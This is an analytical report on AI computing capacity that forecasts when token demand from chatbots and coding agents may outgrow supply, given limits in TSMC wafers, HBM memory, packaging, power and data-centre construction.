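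Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Memory bandwidth probably explains much of the difference, since Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the chips shipped grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

Growth in arithmetic capacity seems to be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, because recent additions make up most of it. Unless sales growth picks up again, the 3.4-fold rate should therefore fall towards 2.5-fold for work limited by arithmetic. Capacity for agents can grow faster than that as long as memory is the limit.

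### What peaks, idle hours and speed guarantees subtract

All these totals assume that the racks run at full capacity all year, but Zhu's fleet, sized for the busiest hour, averaged 69% of capacity. Load varies more over shorter intervals. *ROSE* (2026), which proposes using spare serving capacity for training, finds that the busiest minute of the day carried 1.7 times the average load. A fleet sized for that minute would average 59% of capacity.

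Monitoring software can make this spare capacity look smaller than it is. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. This is probably because a rack looks almost equally busy whether it reads all its weights for a handful of users or for thousands. An operator who reports 61% utilisation at night may have room for several times as many requests.

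Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, multiplies the losses together. Chips have work for 85% of the time, and operators hold back 12% of capacity for bursts. Small batches cost another 6% and maintenance 3%. Of the remaining output, 92% arrives within the promised time and 95% is good enough to use:

0.85 × 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.596

So under 60% of the theoretical output is left to sell. Kingsley assumed every factor rather than measuring it. The assumed idle time and reserve together leave 75%, compared with 69% and 59% from real traffic, so these two assumptions are, if anything, optimistic. Kingsley also calculates that sharing chips among eight customers whose peaks only partly coincide could raise the sellable share to 67%. More customers would add little, since customers in the same region tend to be busy at the same time of day.

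Chips produce fewer tokens in total when a provider promises users high speed, because that promise rules out large batches. In the SemiAnalysis test of the GB200, total output fell steeply as the speed for each user rose.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, 72 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 8,980 | 72,000 |
| 103 | 1,545 | 12,400 |
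| 141 | 733 | 5,900 |

Raising the speed by 60% cuts the output by more than four-fifths. A provider that sells a premium fast tier therefore gives up a lot of capacity.

Users also care how long they wait for the first token. At Microsoft, when the system assigned requests to servers in turn, short requests got stuck behind long ones, and the median wait was 5.9 times what it would have been on an empty server. The usual remedy is to buy more servers and run them at lower load. St. Amant and colleagues instead gave short and long requests separate servers, which roughly halved the number of GPUs needed. Agents make the problem worse, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, because they launch helper agents in bursts, each with a prompt that isn't in the cache.

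### When demand would reach capacity

If demand D grows by a factor g each year and capacity S by a factor h, they meet after t years, when D × gᵗ = S × hᵗ. Solving for t gives

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g/h)

With S five times D, g = 10 and h = 3.4, this gives the eighteen months of the earlier example.

The formula is useful only if D and S refer to the same kind of request. The table uses the same growth rates and pairs the previous section's demand estimates with Epoch AI's capacity figures.

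| Demand | Input per request | D, output tokens per second | S, output tokens per second | Years until they meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All providers | 8,000 | 0.56 billion | 20 billion | 3.3 |
| All providers | 25,000 | 0.195 billion | 6 billion | 3.2 |
| Engineers at Meta's rate | 25,000 | 0.15 billion | 6 billion | 3.4 |
| Engineers at Apple's limit, Kimi prices | 25,000 | 4.1 billion | 6 billion | 0.4 |
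| Engineers at Apple's limit, Kimi prices | 128,000 | 4.1 billion | 0.5 billion | already passed |

Starting from measured traffic, demand would reach capacity in 2029, a little over three years from early 2026. The last row is the basis for Epoch AI's remark that the chips would struggle to serve every engineer's coding agents at the longest contexts, but its demand and capacity figures rest on different assumptions. The demand figure of 4.1 billion assumes requests of 25,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the same $300 a day would buy only about a quarter as many, which lowers D to 1.1 billion, still twice the capacity. The $300 calculation also assumes that 80% of the input comes from the cache, while the capacity figure assumes that none does. With the same caching on both sides, S rises to about 2 billion, and the chips could meet even this extreme level of demand, though only for some months.

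The three-year figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. At these growth rates, each halving of S brings forward the date when demand reaches capacity by about eight months. Replacing Epoch AI's 20 billion with the 3.8 billion from measured speeds cuts the estimate from 3.3 years to 1.8, and applying Kingsley's 60% as well cuts it to 1.3. If all the traffic also went to a model that needs as much computing power to run as GPT-5.5, demand would already have been close to capacity in early 2026. Counting the other 60% of the world's computing power would add about ten months, but only if none of it were used for training.

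The estimate of 3.3 years until demand catches up with capacity depends more on growth rates than on any of these factors. If demand grows 4.6-fold a year, like the traffic on Google's API, and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the estimate rises to nearly 12 years. If demand grows tenfold and capacity 2.6-fold, it falls to 2.7 years. If both grow 4.6-fold, demand never catches up.

World totals also ignore how chips are divided among companies. OpenAI could not use spare racks at Google when it ran short in September 2026. Each company has its own D and S, and its training runs compete for the same chips. A company's shortage can begin years before the world's.

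## Forecasting how many chips and how much memory can be made

Capacity can grow only as fast as factories turn out accelerators, and no single company makes one from start to finish. Nvidia designs its chips and relies on suppliers to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces the processors, three other companies produce most of the memory, packaging plants join the two, and manufacturers such as Foxconn build racks from the result. If a stage can supply C parts a year and each accelerator needs u of them, that stage can support C/u accelerators, so

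accelerators per year = the lowest C/u of any stage

The stage with the lowest figure is the binding constraint, and expanding any other stage adds nothing to output.

### Logic wafers

TSMC makes processors, also called logic chips, on silicon discs known as wafers. Its 3-nanometre process, N3, went on sale in 2023 and was at first used mainly for phone and PC chips. In 2026 the main accelerator families, including Nvidia's Rubin chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to N3 at almost the same time. TSMC also uses N3 wafers to make a Rubin rack's network switches and its CPUs, the general-purpose processors that coordinate the accelerators.

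*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study from March, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It forecasts that TSMC will run N3 above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other fabs (chip factories).

The rise in AI's share from 60% to 86% would give AI about 43% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. A gain this large could not be repeated, because only 14% of the wafers would then be left to shift from phones and PCs.

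Chiam and colleagues also calculate how many GPUs could be made from wafers used for phone chips. Phone chips account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and a quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. These would fill 9,700 racks of 72 GPUs, compared with the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That would be a substantial gain, but only if there were also enough memory and packaging for the extra GPUs.

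A new fab takes two to three years to build, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, published in April 2026. TSMC can't simply put more machines into its existing fabs, because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space that chipmaking requires. 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives these dates for new N3 fabs:

| Site | Start of volume production |
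| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Output takes time to build up after those dates, so the fabs will add much more in 2028 than in 2027. Two other measures increase the supply of N3 wafers sooner. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to N3, and it plans to more than double its capacity in 2027 for N2, the process after N3. As phone makers move their newest chips to N2, they free N3 wafers for accelerators.

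### Memory

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The Economist reports that by April 2026 all three had sold most of that year's supply.

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times for HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026. Making that 9% would take over a fifth of the DRAM wafer area at the three-to-one ratio.

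The same ratio limits how much a slump in consumer electronics would help. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and similar products would release 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But the wafers used to make that DRAM would yield only a third as much HBM, or about a quarter of demand. They expect a decline of 10 to 15%, which would free enough wafers to meet 11 to 16% of HBM demand, and they believe memory makers had already planned for a decline of that size.

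Ordinary servers also compete for DRAM, and AI increases their demand for it. Agents run searches and software tools on CPUs, and The Economist cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every twelve. The CPUs in Rubin racks also carry three times as much ordinary memory as those in the previous generation. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm TrendForce, manufacturers are moving capacity from phones and PCs to servers, and the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027.

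This competition has made ordinary DRAM more profitable. HBM used to earn higher margins, but in March Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with or passed those on contracted HBM. Memory makers therefore have little reason to move wafers to HBM unless accelerator companies pay more in the next round of contracts.

Alderson, a blogger who follows AI infrastructure, records that the price of one type of PC memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Contract prices for DRAM rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). TrendForce expects another 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter. Together, these increases would nearly triple the price in nine months.

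The slower price rise at the end of the year is weak evidence that the shortage is easing. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) explains that nearly half of purchases now fall under long-term contracts with price ceilings, and that phone and PC makers can hardly pay more. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expects the makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since total output is unlikely to fall that much while factories are full.

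### Packaging and racks

The next stage mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a layer of silicon, so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck earlier in the AI boom. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered its supply tight but easing. TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers can fill, and customers can also turn to Amkor, to ASE's subsidiary SPIL, or to Intel's competing method.

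Each package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should start in the second half of 2027. The full increase is due in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement, even though Kinsus is expanding at an existing site. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes similar billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with new supply arriving from 2027 through 2028.

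Assembly is much quicker. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. That speed depends on having a building with power ready.

### How the constraint moves

Suppose that in year 0 there is enough logic for 100,000 racks, enough memory for 80,000 and enough packaging for 150,000. Logic then grows 40% a year, memory doubles and packaging grows 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

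| Year | Logic, thousand racks | Memory, thousand racks | Packaging, thousand racks | Racks built, thousands | Binding constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 150 | 80 | memory |
| 1 | 140 | 160 | 165 | 140 | logic |
| 2 | 196 | 320 | 182 | 182 | packaging |

In the first year output rises 75%, which doesn't match the growth rate of any of the three stages. Memory is the constraint at first, so output grows quickly until logic becomes the constraint. Additional memory is then of no use, and enough for 20,000 racks is left without processors. In the second year logic would allow 40% growth, but packaging, which had plenty of spare capacity two years before, limits growth to 30%. Projecting the first year's 75% growth forward would have given a forecast of 245,000 racks.

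A change of design can also shift the constraint. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell chip used in the GB200 rack. If each rack built in year 1 needed 50% more memory, the memory for 160,000 racks would equip only 107,000. Memory would still be the constraint, and rack output would grow by a third. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, has about four times Rubin's HBM, so even if HBM output doubled, it would equip only half as many Rubin Ultra chips as the original output would equip Rubin chips, though each Rubin Ultra is more powerful.

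Converting a forecast of wafer or HBM output into a number of accelerators requires knowing which accelerators the companies will build. Chiam and colleagues expected memory to become the next constraint if phone makers gave up N3 wafers. It is hard to tell whether memory will be the constraint in 2027, because supply is short at both TSMC and the memory makers, and neither publishes its output by customer.

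### From revenue to computing power

Nvidia's results are a useful check on these forecasts. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and its data-centre revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion. Nvidia doesn't publish how many accelerators it shipped, so an analyst has to separate growth in units from growth in price, and then allow for faster chips:

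revenue growth = growth in units × growth in price per unit

growth in computing power = growth in units × growth in speed per unit

If the average price per accelerator had risen 20%, for example, a 2.1-fold rise in data-centre revenue would mean 1.75 times as many units were shipped. If each unit were also 1.5 times as fast, as the GB300 is relative to the GB200, the computing power shipped would have grown 2.6-fold. The 20% is an assumption, but the result is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power manufacturers add each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

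Computing power grew 2.5-fold and revenue grew 2.1-fold, so a dollar bought about 19% more computing power than a year before. Kerravala reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year, which runs to January 2028. If computing power per dollar rises by the same 19% again, the computing power Nvidia ships would grow 2.1-fold.

That is well below the 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity assumed so far. If capacity grew only 2.1-fold a year, tenfold annual growth in demand would use up the spare capacity in 2.3 years instead of 3.3, and 4.6-fold growth would use it up in 4.6 years instead of nearly 12. Growth in total installed capacity would slow only gradually, though, and capacity for agents may grow faster.

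Nvidia's supply commitments are harder to interpret. They stood at $279 billion in August, mainly for long-term memory contracts (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*), and had reached $390 billion by November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The total rose 40% in three months, to about 13 times Nvidia's cost of sales for the quarter. But some of the agreements run to the end of the decade, and higher memory prices raise the total without adding any chips.

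Price rises distort cloud companies' spending even more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending would rise from 47% to 68%. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's outlook, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue, so the 68% is probably too high. Even so, a 50% rise in spending could pay for far less than 50% more capacity.

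Rising prices also make the memory industry's revenue a poor measure of how much memory it sells. In November, 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's price forecast for each quarter. Combined with the price increases of 2026, the quarterly forecasts imply that the average price in 2027 will be about 60% above the 2026 average, which leaves only about 7% for growth in the quantity sold. Quantity will probably grow more than that, because price ceilings and HBM contracts kept many buyers from paying the full increases.

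### Why suppliers expand cautiously

The Economist compared capital spending at the five largest cloud companies with that at about 50 of the biggest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment. Between 2024 and 2026 the cloud companies' annual spending rose 190%, from $234 billion to $677 billion, while the suppliers' rose 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion. Higher prices account for part of the cloud companies' increase, so the gap in physical expansion is smaller than the gap in spending, but still large.

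Suppliers have good reason to be cautious about adding capacity. A fab that TSMC orders today will open in two or three years and must then stay busy for many years to repay its cost. If AI demand disappoints, a cloud company can cancel its next order, but TSMC still owns the fab. Memory makers faced this problem again in 2022 and 2023, when demand for electronics fell after the pandemic boom, prices collapsed and all three big producers lost money.

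TSMC expanded cautiously for years after the AI boom began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues point out that its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and The Economist calculates that this spending fell as a share of sales, from about half in 2022 to a third in 2026. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached a planned level, but it no longer does so for N3. Its 2026 capital budget has risen from the roughly $55 billion reported in April to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

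Before committing that money, TSMC sent its own teams to check on construction and power supply at American data centres. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports that TSMC had concluded that demand exceeds supply even after allowing for power and customers' finances. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year. That figure includes older processes, so N3 can grow much faster, but TSMC says that chipmaking equipment is in short supply.

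Shortages are profitable, which gives memory makers another reason to expand slowly. Industry revenue from DRAM rose 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to over $192.6 billion. A producer that expands quickly gives up some of its margin and risks causing the next glut.

Long-term contracts move some of the risk of expanding from suppliers to the buyer. If Nvidia has to pay for memory or substrates whether or not it can sell the accelerators, its suppliers can expand with more confidence, though the new capacity takes just as long to build.

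### When supply may catch up

Most forecasters expect the shortage to ease substantially in 2028, but nearly all of them have a commercial interest in the market. For example, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cites the general manager of Team Group, which buys DRAM chips and sells them as memory modules.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest | Source |
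| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, October 2026 | Supply tighter in 2027 than in 2026 | Sells the wafers, and gains if customers commit early | 박 |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | DRAM tight throughout 2027, with prices possibly flat in the second half | Sells research to the industry and investors | 金融界 |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | Memory prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research | EconoTimes |
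| Team Group and others, September 2026 | DRAM shortage worsens in 2027 | Module makers gain if customers buy early | Han |
| SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | N3 short for two more years | Sells supply forecasts | Chiam and colleagues |
| Alderson, about March 2026 | Large improvement when new fabs open in 2028 | None apparent | Alderson |

TSMC's forecast is less firm than it looks. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that, on the same earnings call, the company's chief executive could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders. TSMC's building programme is better evidence than its opinion of the market, since an empty fab would cost it billions.

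Flat memory prices in late 2027 would mean only that the shortage had stopped getting worse, because prices would still be several times what they were in early 2026.

Independent forecasts can still be wrong. Alderson also argued that DRAM would cap AI infrastructure at about 15 gigawatts until 2027. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Nvidia's data-centre revenue from a single quarter corresponds to about 3.6 gigawatts, or more than 14 gigawatts a year from one supplier. Higher hardware prices would reduce that number, but the cap was probably too low.

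The Economist expects Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a chip factory meant to outproduce today's entire industry, to start in 2028 at the earliest and at a fraction of its planned scale. TSMC is still discussing whether to run it. Growth in accelerator output in 2027 therefore depends mainly on the first new N3 fabs, converted equipment and how many more wafers move from phone and PC chips to accelerators.

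## Adding the time it takes to build and power data centres

An accelerator produces no tokens until someone installs it in a building with electricity, cooling and a network connection. Microsoft ran short of such buildings in 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast late that year that he had no shortage of chips, but "I don't have warm shells to plug into", Tom's Hardware reports. A warm shell is a building that already has power and other essentials, so the owner only has to bring in the racks.

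### How much computing fits in a gigawatt

Developers describe the size of a site by its IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or by its facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI, facility power is usually about 1.3 times IT power.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. If each of the newer chips there does the work of 2.5 H100s, a rack of 72 takes about 145 kilowatts, including its share of the networking. At a round 140 kilowatts,

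racks per gigawatt of facility power = 1,000,000 / 1.3 / 140 = 5,500

The figures below come from multiplying by two estimates of a GB200 rack's output, Epoch AI's 400,000 tokens a second and the 72,000 that SemiAnalysis measured.

| | One gigawatt of IT power | One gigawatt of facility power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racks | 7,100 | 5,500 |
| Accelerators | 510,000 | 400,000 |
| Output tokens per second, Epoch AI's rate | 2.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
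| Output tokens per second, measured rate | 0.5 billion | 0.4 billion |

These figures are for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 input tokens per request, and they rise as chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing power doubles every seven, so computing power per watt grows by about 40% a year.

The 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 need about 6.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 8.7 gigawatts with overheads. The Tribune's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that 8.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity became operational in 2025. Those racks would have filled at least three-quarters of that capacity, before counting Google's and Amazon's chips or ordinary servers.

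Jefferies put demand for 2025 at 21.1 gigawatts, which leaves a deficit of about 12. More than half of the 20.4-gigawatt deficit since 2021 therefore arose in that one year. The Tribune doesn't define "demand". Jefferies argues that forecasts of chip volumes imply more gigawatts than builders can deliver, so the term probably means the space that cloud companies want for the chips they plan to buy. This differs from users' demand for tokens, because a cloud company can order space for users who never arrive.

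The 8.9 gigawatts may also be too low, because Jefferies probably counts only part of the market. iTNews Asia's *APAC's AI ambitions are hitting a wall* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, which would be over two-fifths of the world's new capacity if the Jefferies figure were complete.

### The schedule of a large site

To build a data centre, a developer has to secure land, obtain permits, apply for a grid connection, order transformers and switchgear, put up the building, install the cooling, and then test everything under load, which is called commissioning. This can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of construction delays.

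The grid connection is usually the slowest step. The property firm JLL estimates that it takes four years, according to RCR Wireless' *Data center demand outpaces supply, JLL warns*, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Connections take this long partly because the utility may have to build new lines, and a transmission project takes about a decade, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. iTNews Asia reports that AI data centres in Western Europe often run at half capacity while they wait for a larger connection.

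Most of the critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive. Knuhtsen and colleagues found suppliers quoting three to five years for certain bushings, small parts without which a large transformer can't be delivered. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. New factories will take years to add supply. Hitachi Energy announced one in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

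Construction itself is fairly quick, typically taking 12 to 18 months according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Fit-out adds another 150 days, according to Epoch AI.

Permits, equipment orders and the grid application can all proceed at once, so the slowest of them sets the date:

time to open = max(permits + construction, equipment, power) + fit-out

The table assumes a year for permits, 18 months for construction and two years for equipment.

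| Case | Permits + construction, years | Equipment, years | Power, years | Fit-out, years | Total, years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical grid connection | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Same, but construction takes six months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Slow metropolitan area | 2.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| On-site power within two years | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Faster construction doesn't open a data centre sooner if the site is still waiting for a grid connection. Once the developer finds another source of power, the opening date depends on how long construction takes, so prefabricated modules or a converted warehouse save time. This is why xAI could open Colossus so quickly while other developers wait for years.

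Experienced developers start the slow steps early, holding land in several places and ordering transformers before they have settled the design. Newcomers tend to allow too little time for the final stages of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a site in New Jersey where DataOne, a developer with no American track record, promised the cloud company Nebius a 50-megawatt building in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries delayed the project by two months, and the cooling and electrical work took longer still. The building took ten or eleven months, which is very fast for the industry.

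### Ways round the grid

Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI puts the cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If that hardware has a useful life of five years, it loses $6 billion of its value when it sits idle for a year without electricity. If on-site generation cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than the grid, running the site's 1.3 gigawatts of facility power all year would cost an extra $570 million. The $6 billion saved by opening a year earlier would cover that extra cost for about ten years.

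| Method | What it costs the developer | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site gas turbines or fuel cells | The plant and its fuel, with 10–15% paid in advance to hold a place in the queue | Turbine backlog, air permits, gas pipelines |
| Batteries | The batteries, usually on top of a grid connection | They cover hours of shortage, not a continuous load |
| Flexible load | Lost output whenever the grid is short | The utility has to agree to connect the site on these terms |
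| Older sites | Stronger floors and liquid cooling, or chips that need neither | Few have room |
| Land that already has a connection | A higher price for the land | Such land is scarce |

Gas power is the main choice for the largest sites. Epoch AI explains that it is relatively cheap, available all day and fairly quick to build, and that some owners plan to rely more on the grid later. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power. But so many developers have chosen gas that there is a queue for turbines, which is expected to last into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A developer that orders a turbine today may therefore wait about as long as it would for a typical grid connection, unless it has already paid for a place in the queue.

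Batteries let a utility connect a data centre whose demand the grid can meet for all but a few hours, by supplying stored power during those hours. Oracle is paying for batteries on the system of DTE, a Michigan utility, to support its load there. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a dedicated power plant.

Flexible load needs no new equipment, because the data centre's owner agrees to use less power when the grid is short of it. Providers can delay batch jobs, pause training or send requests to a distant site that has spare chips.

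Older sites already have power, but few can take the newest racks. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that these racks can draw 120 to 250 kilowatts each and may need reinforced floors. Anthony's source is an executive at SambaNova, which sells air-cooled racks for older sites. Space is also scarce in the primary markets, where developers most want it. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that these markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, with 1.4% of it vacant. That leaves about 150 megawatts, less than a fifth of Abilene's capacity.

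### Local opposition and rules for large loads

On-site power can also be delayed, as happened at a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK are building for OpenAI in New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues follow the case through state and federal filings. The developers planned two gas plants and asked for nitrogen-oxide limits just below the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

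In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still projects completion in 2028, at 1,750 megawatts of IT power. The 2027 and 2028 dates look hard to meet without a pipeline.

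Bans on construction have mattered less so far. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause new data centres. Maine's bill would have imposed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity there. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that such measures mostly affect early-stage projects or places without data centres, and that developers who meet resistance usually move elsewhere. This is good evidence for 2026, but sites due in 2028 or later still need permits, and CBRE now lists local approvals alongside power as a constraint on construction.

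Grid operators also have to assess requests for far more projects than developers will ever build. By April 2026 ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, was assessing over 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the total. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the data-centre demand "phantom", which leaves around 46 gigawatts from serious projects, more than half of the state's record peak.

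A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts in supply when the grid is short of power. Speculative applications have since slowed. The fee is trivial for a company planning a billion-dollar building, so the other two conditions probably explain most of the slowdown. In Ohio, the utility AEP went further and temporarily paused all new data-centre connections.

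### What opens on time

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate examined 140 data centre projects, totalling 16 gigawatts, that developers planned to complete that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30 to 50% of them to open late or never. Axios adds that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Each building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, so most of that capacity could not open in 2026.

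Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list consists largely of announcements, which cost almost nothing to make. Sightline found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, but satellite images show more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis' forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for buildings the cloud companies own, and by less than 5% for leased ones. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells this one to investors.

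Few dispute that announcements overstate what will be built. SynMax, which tracks sites by satellite, found that developers had claimed nearly 600 projects and over 30 gigawatts for 2026, but only about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts were likely. Delays to serious projects matter more for capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports, from SynMax data, that some major projects will miss their dates by more than three months, which the companies deny. QTS, a developer that publishes its progress, had a pipeline of nearly 5 gigawatts. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of it was still under construction after the promised completion date of the end of 2025.

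Epoch AI's records are a cleaner test because they cover large sites that were already well advanced. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five of these sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. Multiplying each site's latest IT power by 1.3 estimates its current facility power, which shows its progress towards a gigawatt.

| Site | Forecast date for one gigawatt | Facility power, November 2026, gigawatts |
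| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.35 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.62 |
| Microsoft, near Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.83 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.07 |

Three of the five sites have passed a gigawatt. Abilene probably missed its July date, because in late May Epoch AI recorded only half the computing power the site has now and expected the rest in November. The two sites still below a gigawatt are six to eight months behind the forecast, though Epoch AI says about one in five of its power estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Delays at well-financed sites seem to last months, but many speculative projects will never open.

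A delay of a few months has a modest effect on when a shortage begins. If every new site opened three months late while capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, capacity at any time would be about 26% lower. If demand grew tenfold a year, the shortage would begin three to four months sooner.

### Which limit binds in each year

Chips can wait for buildings, and buildings can wait for chips. The comparison therefore has to use running totals, both in gigawatts:

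accelerators in service = min(all chips delivered, all powered space for them)

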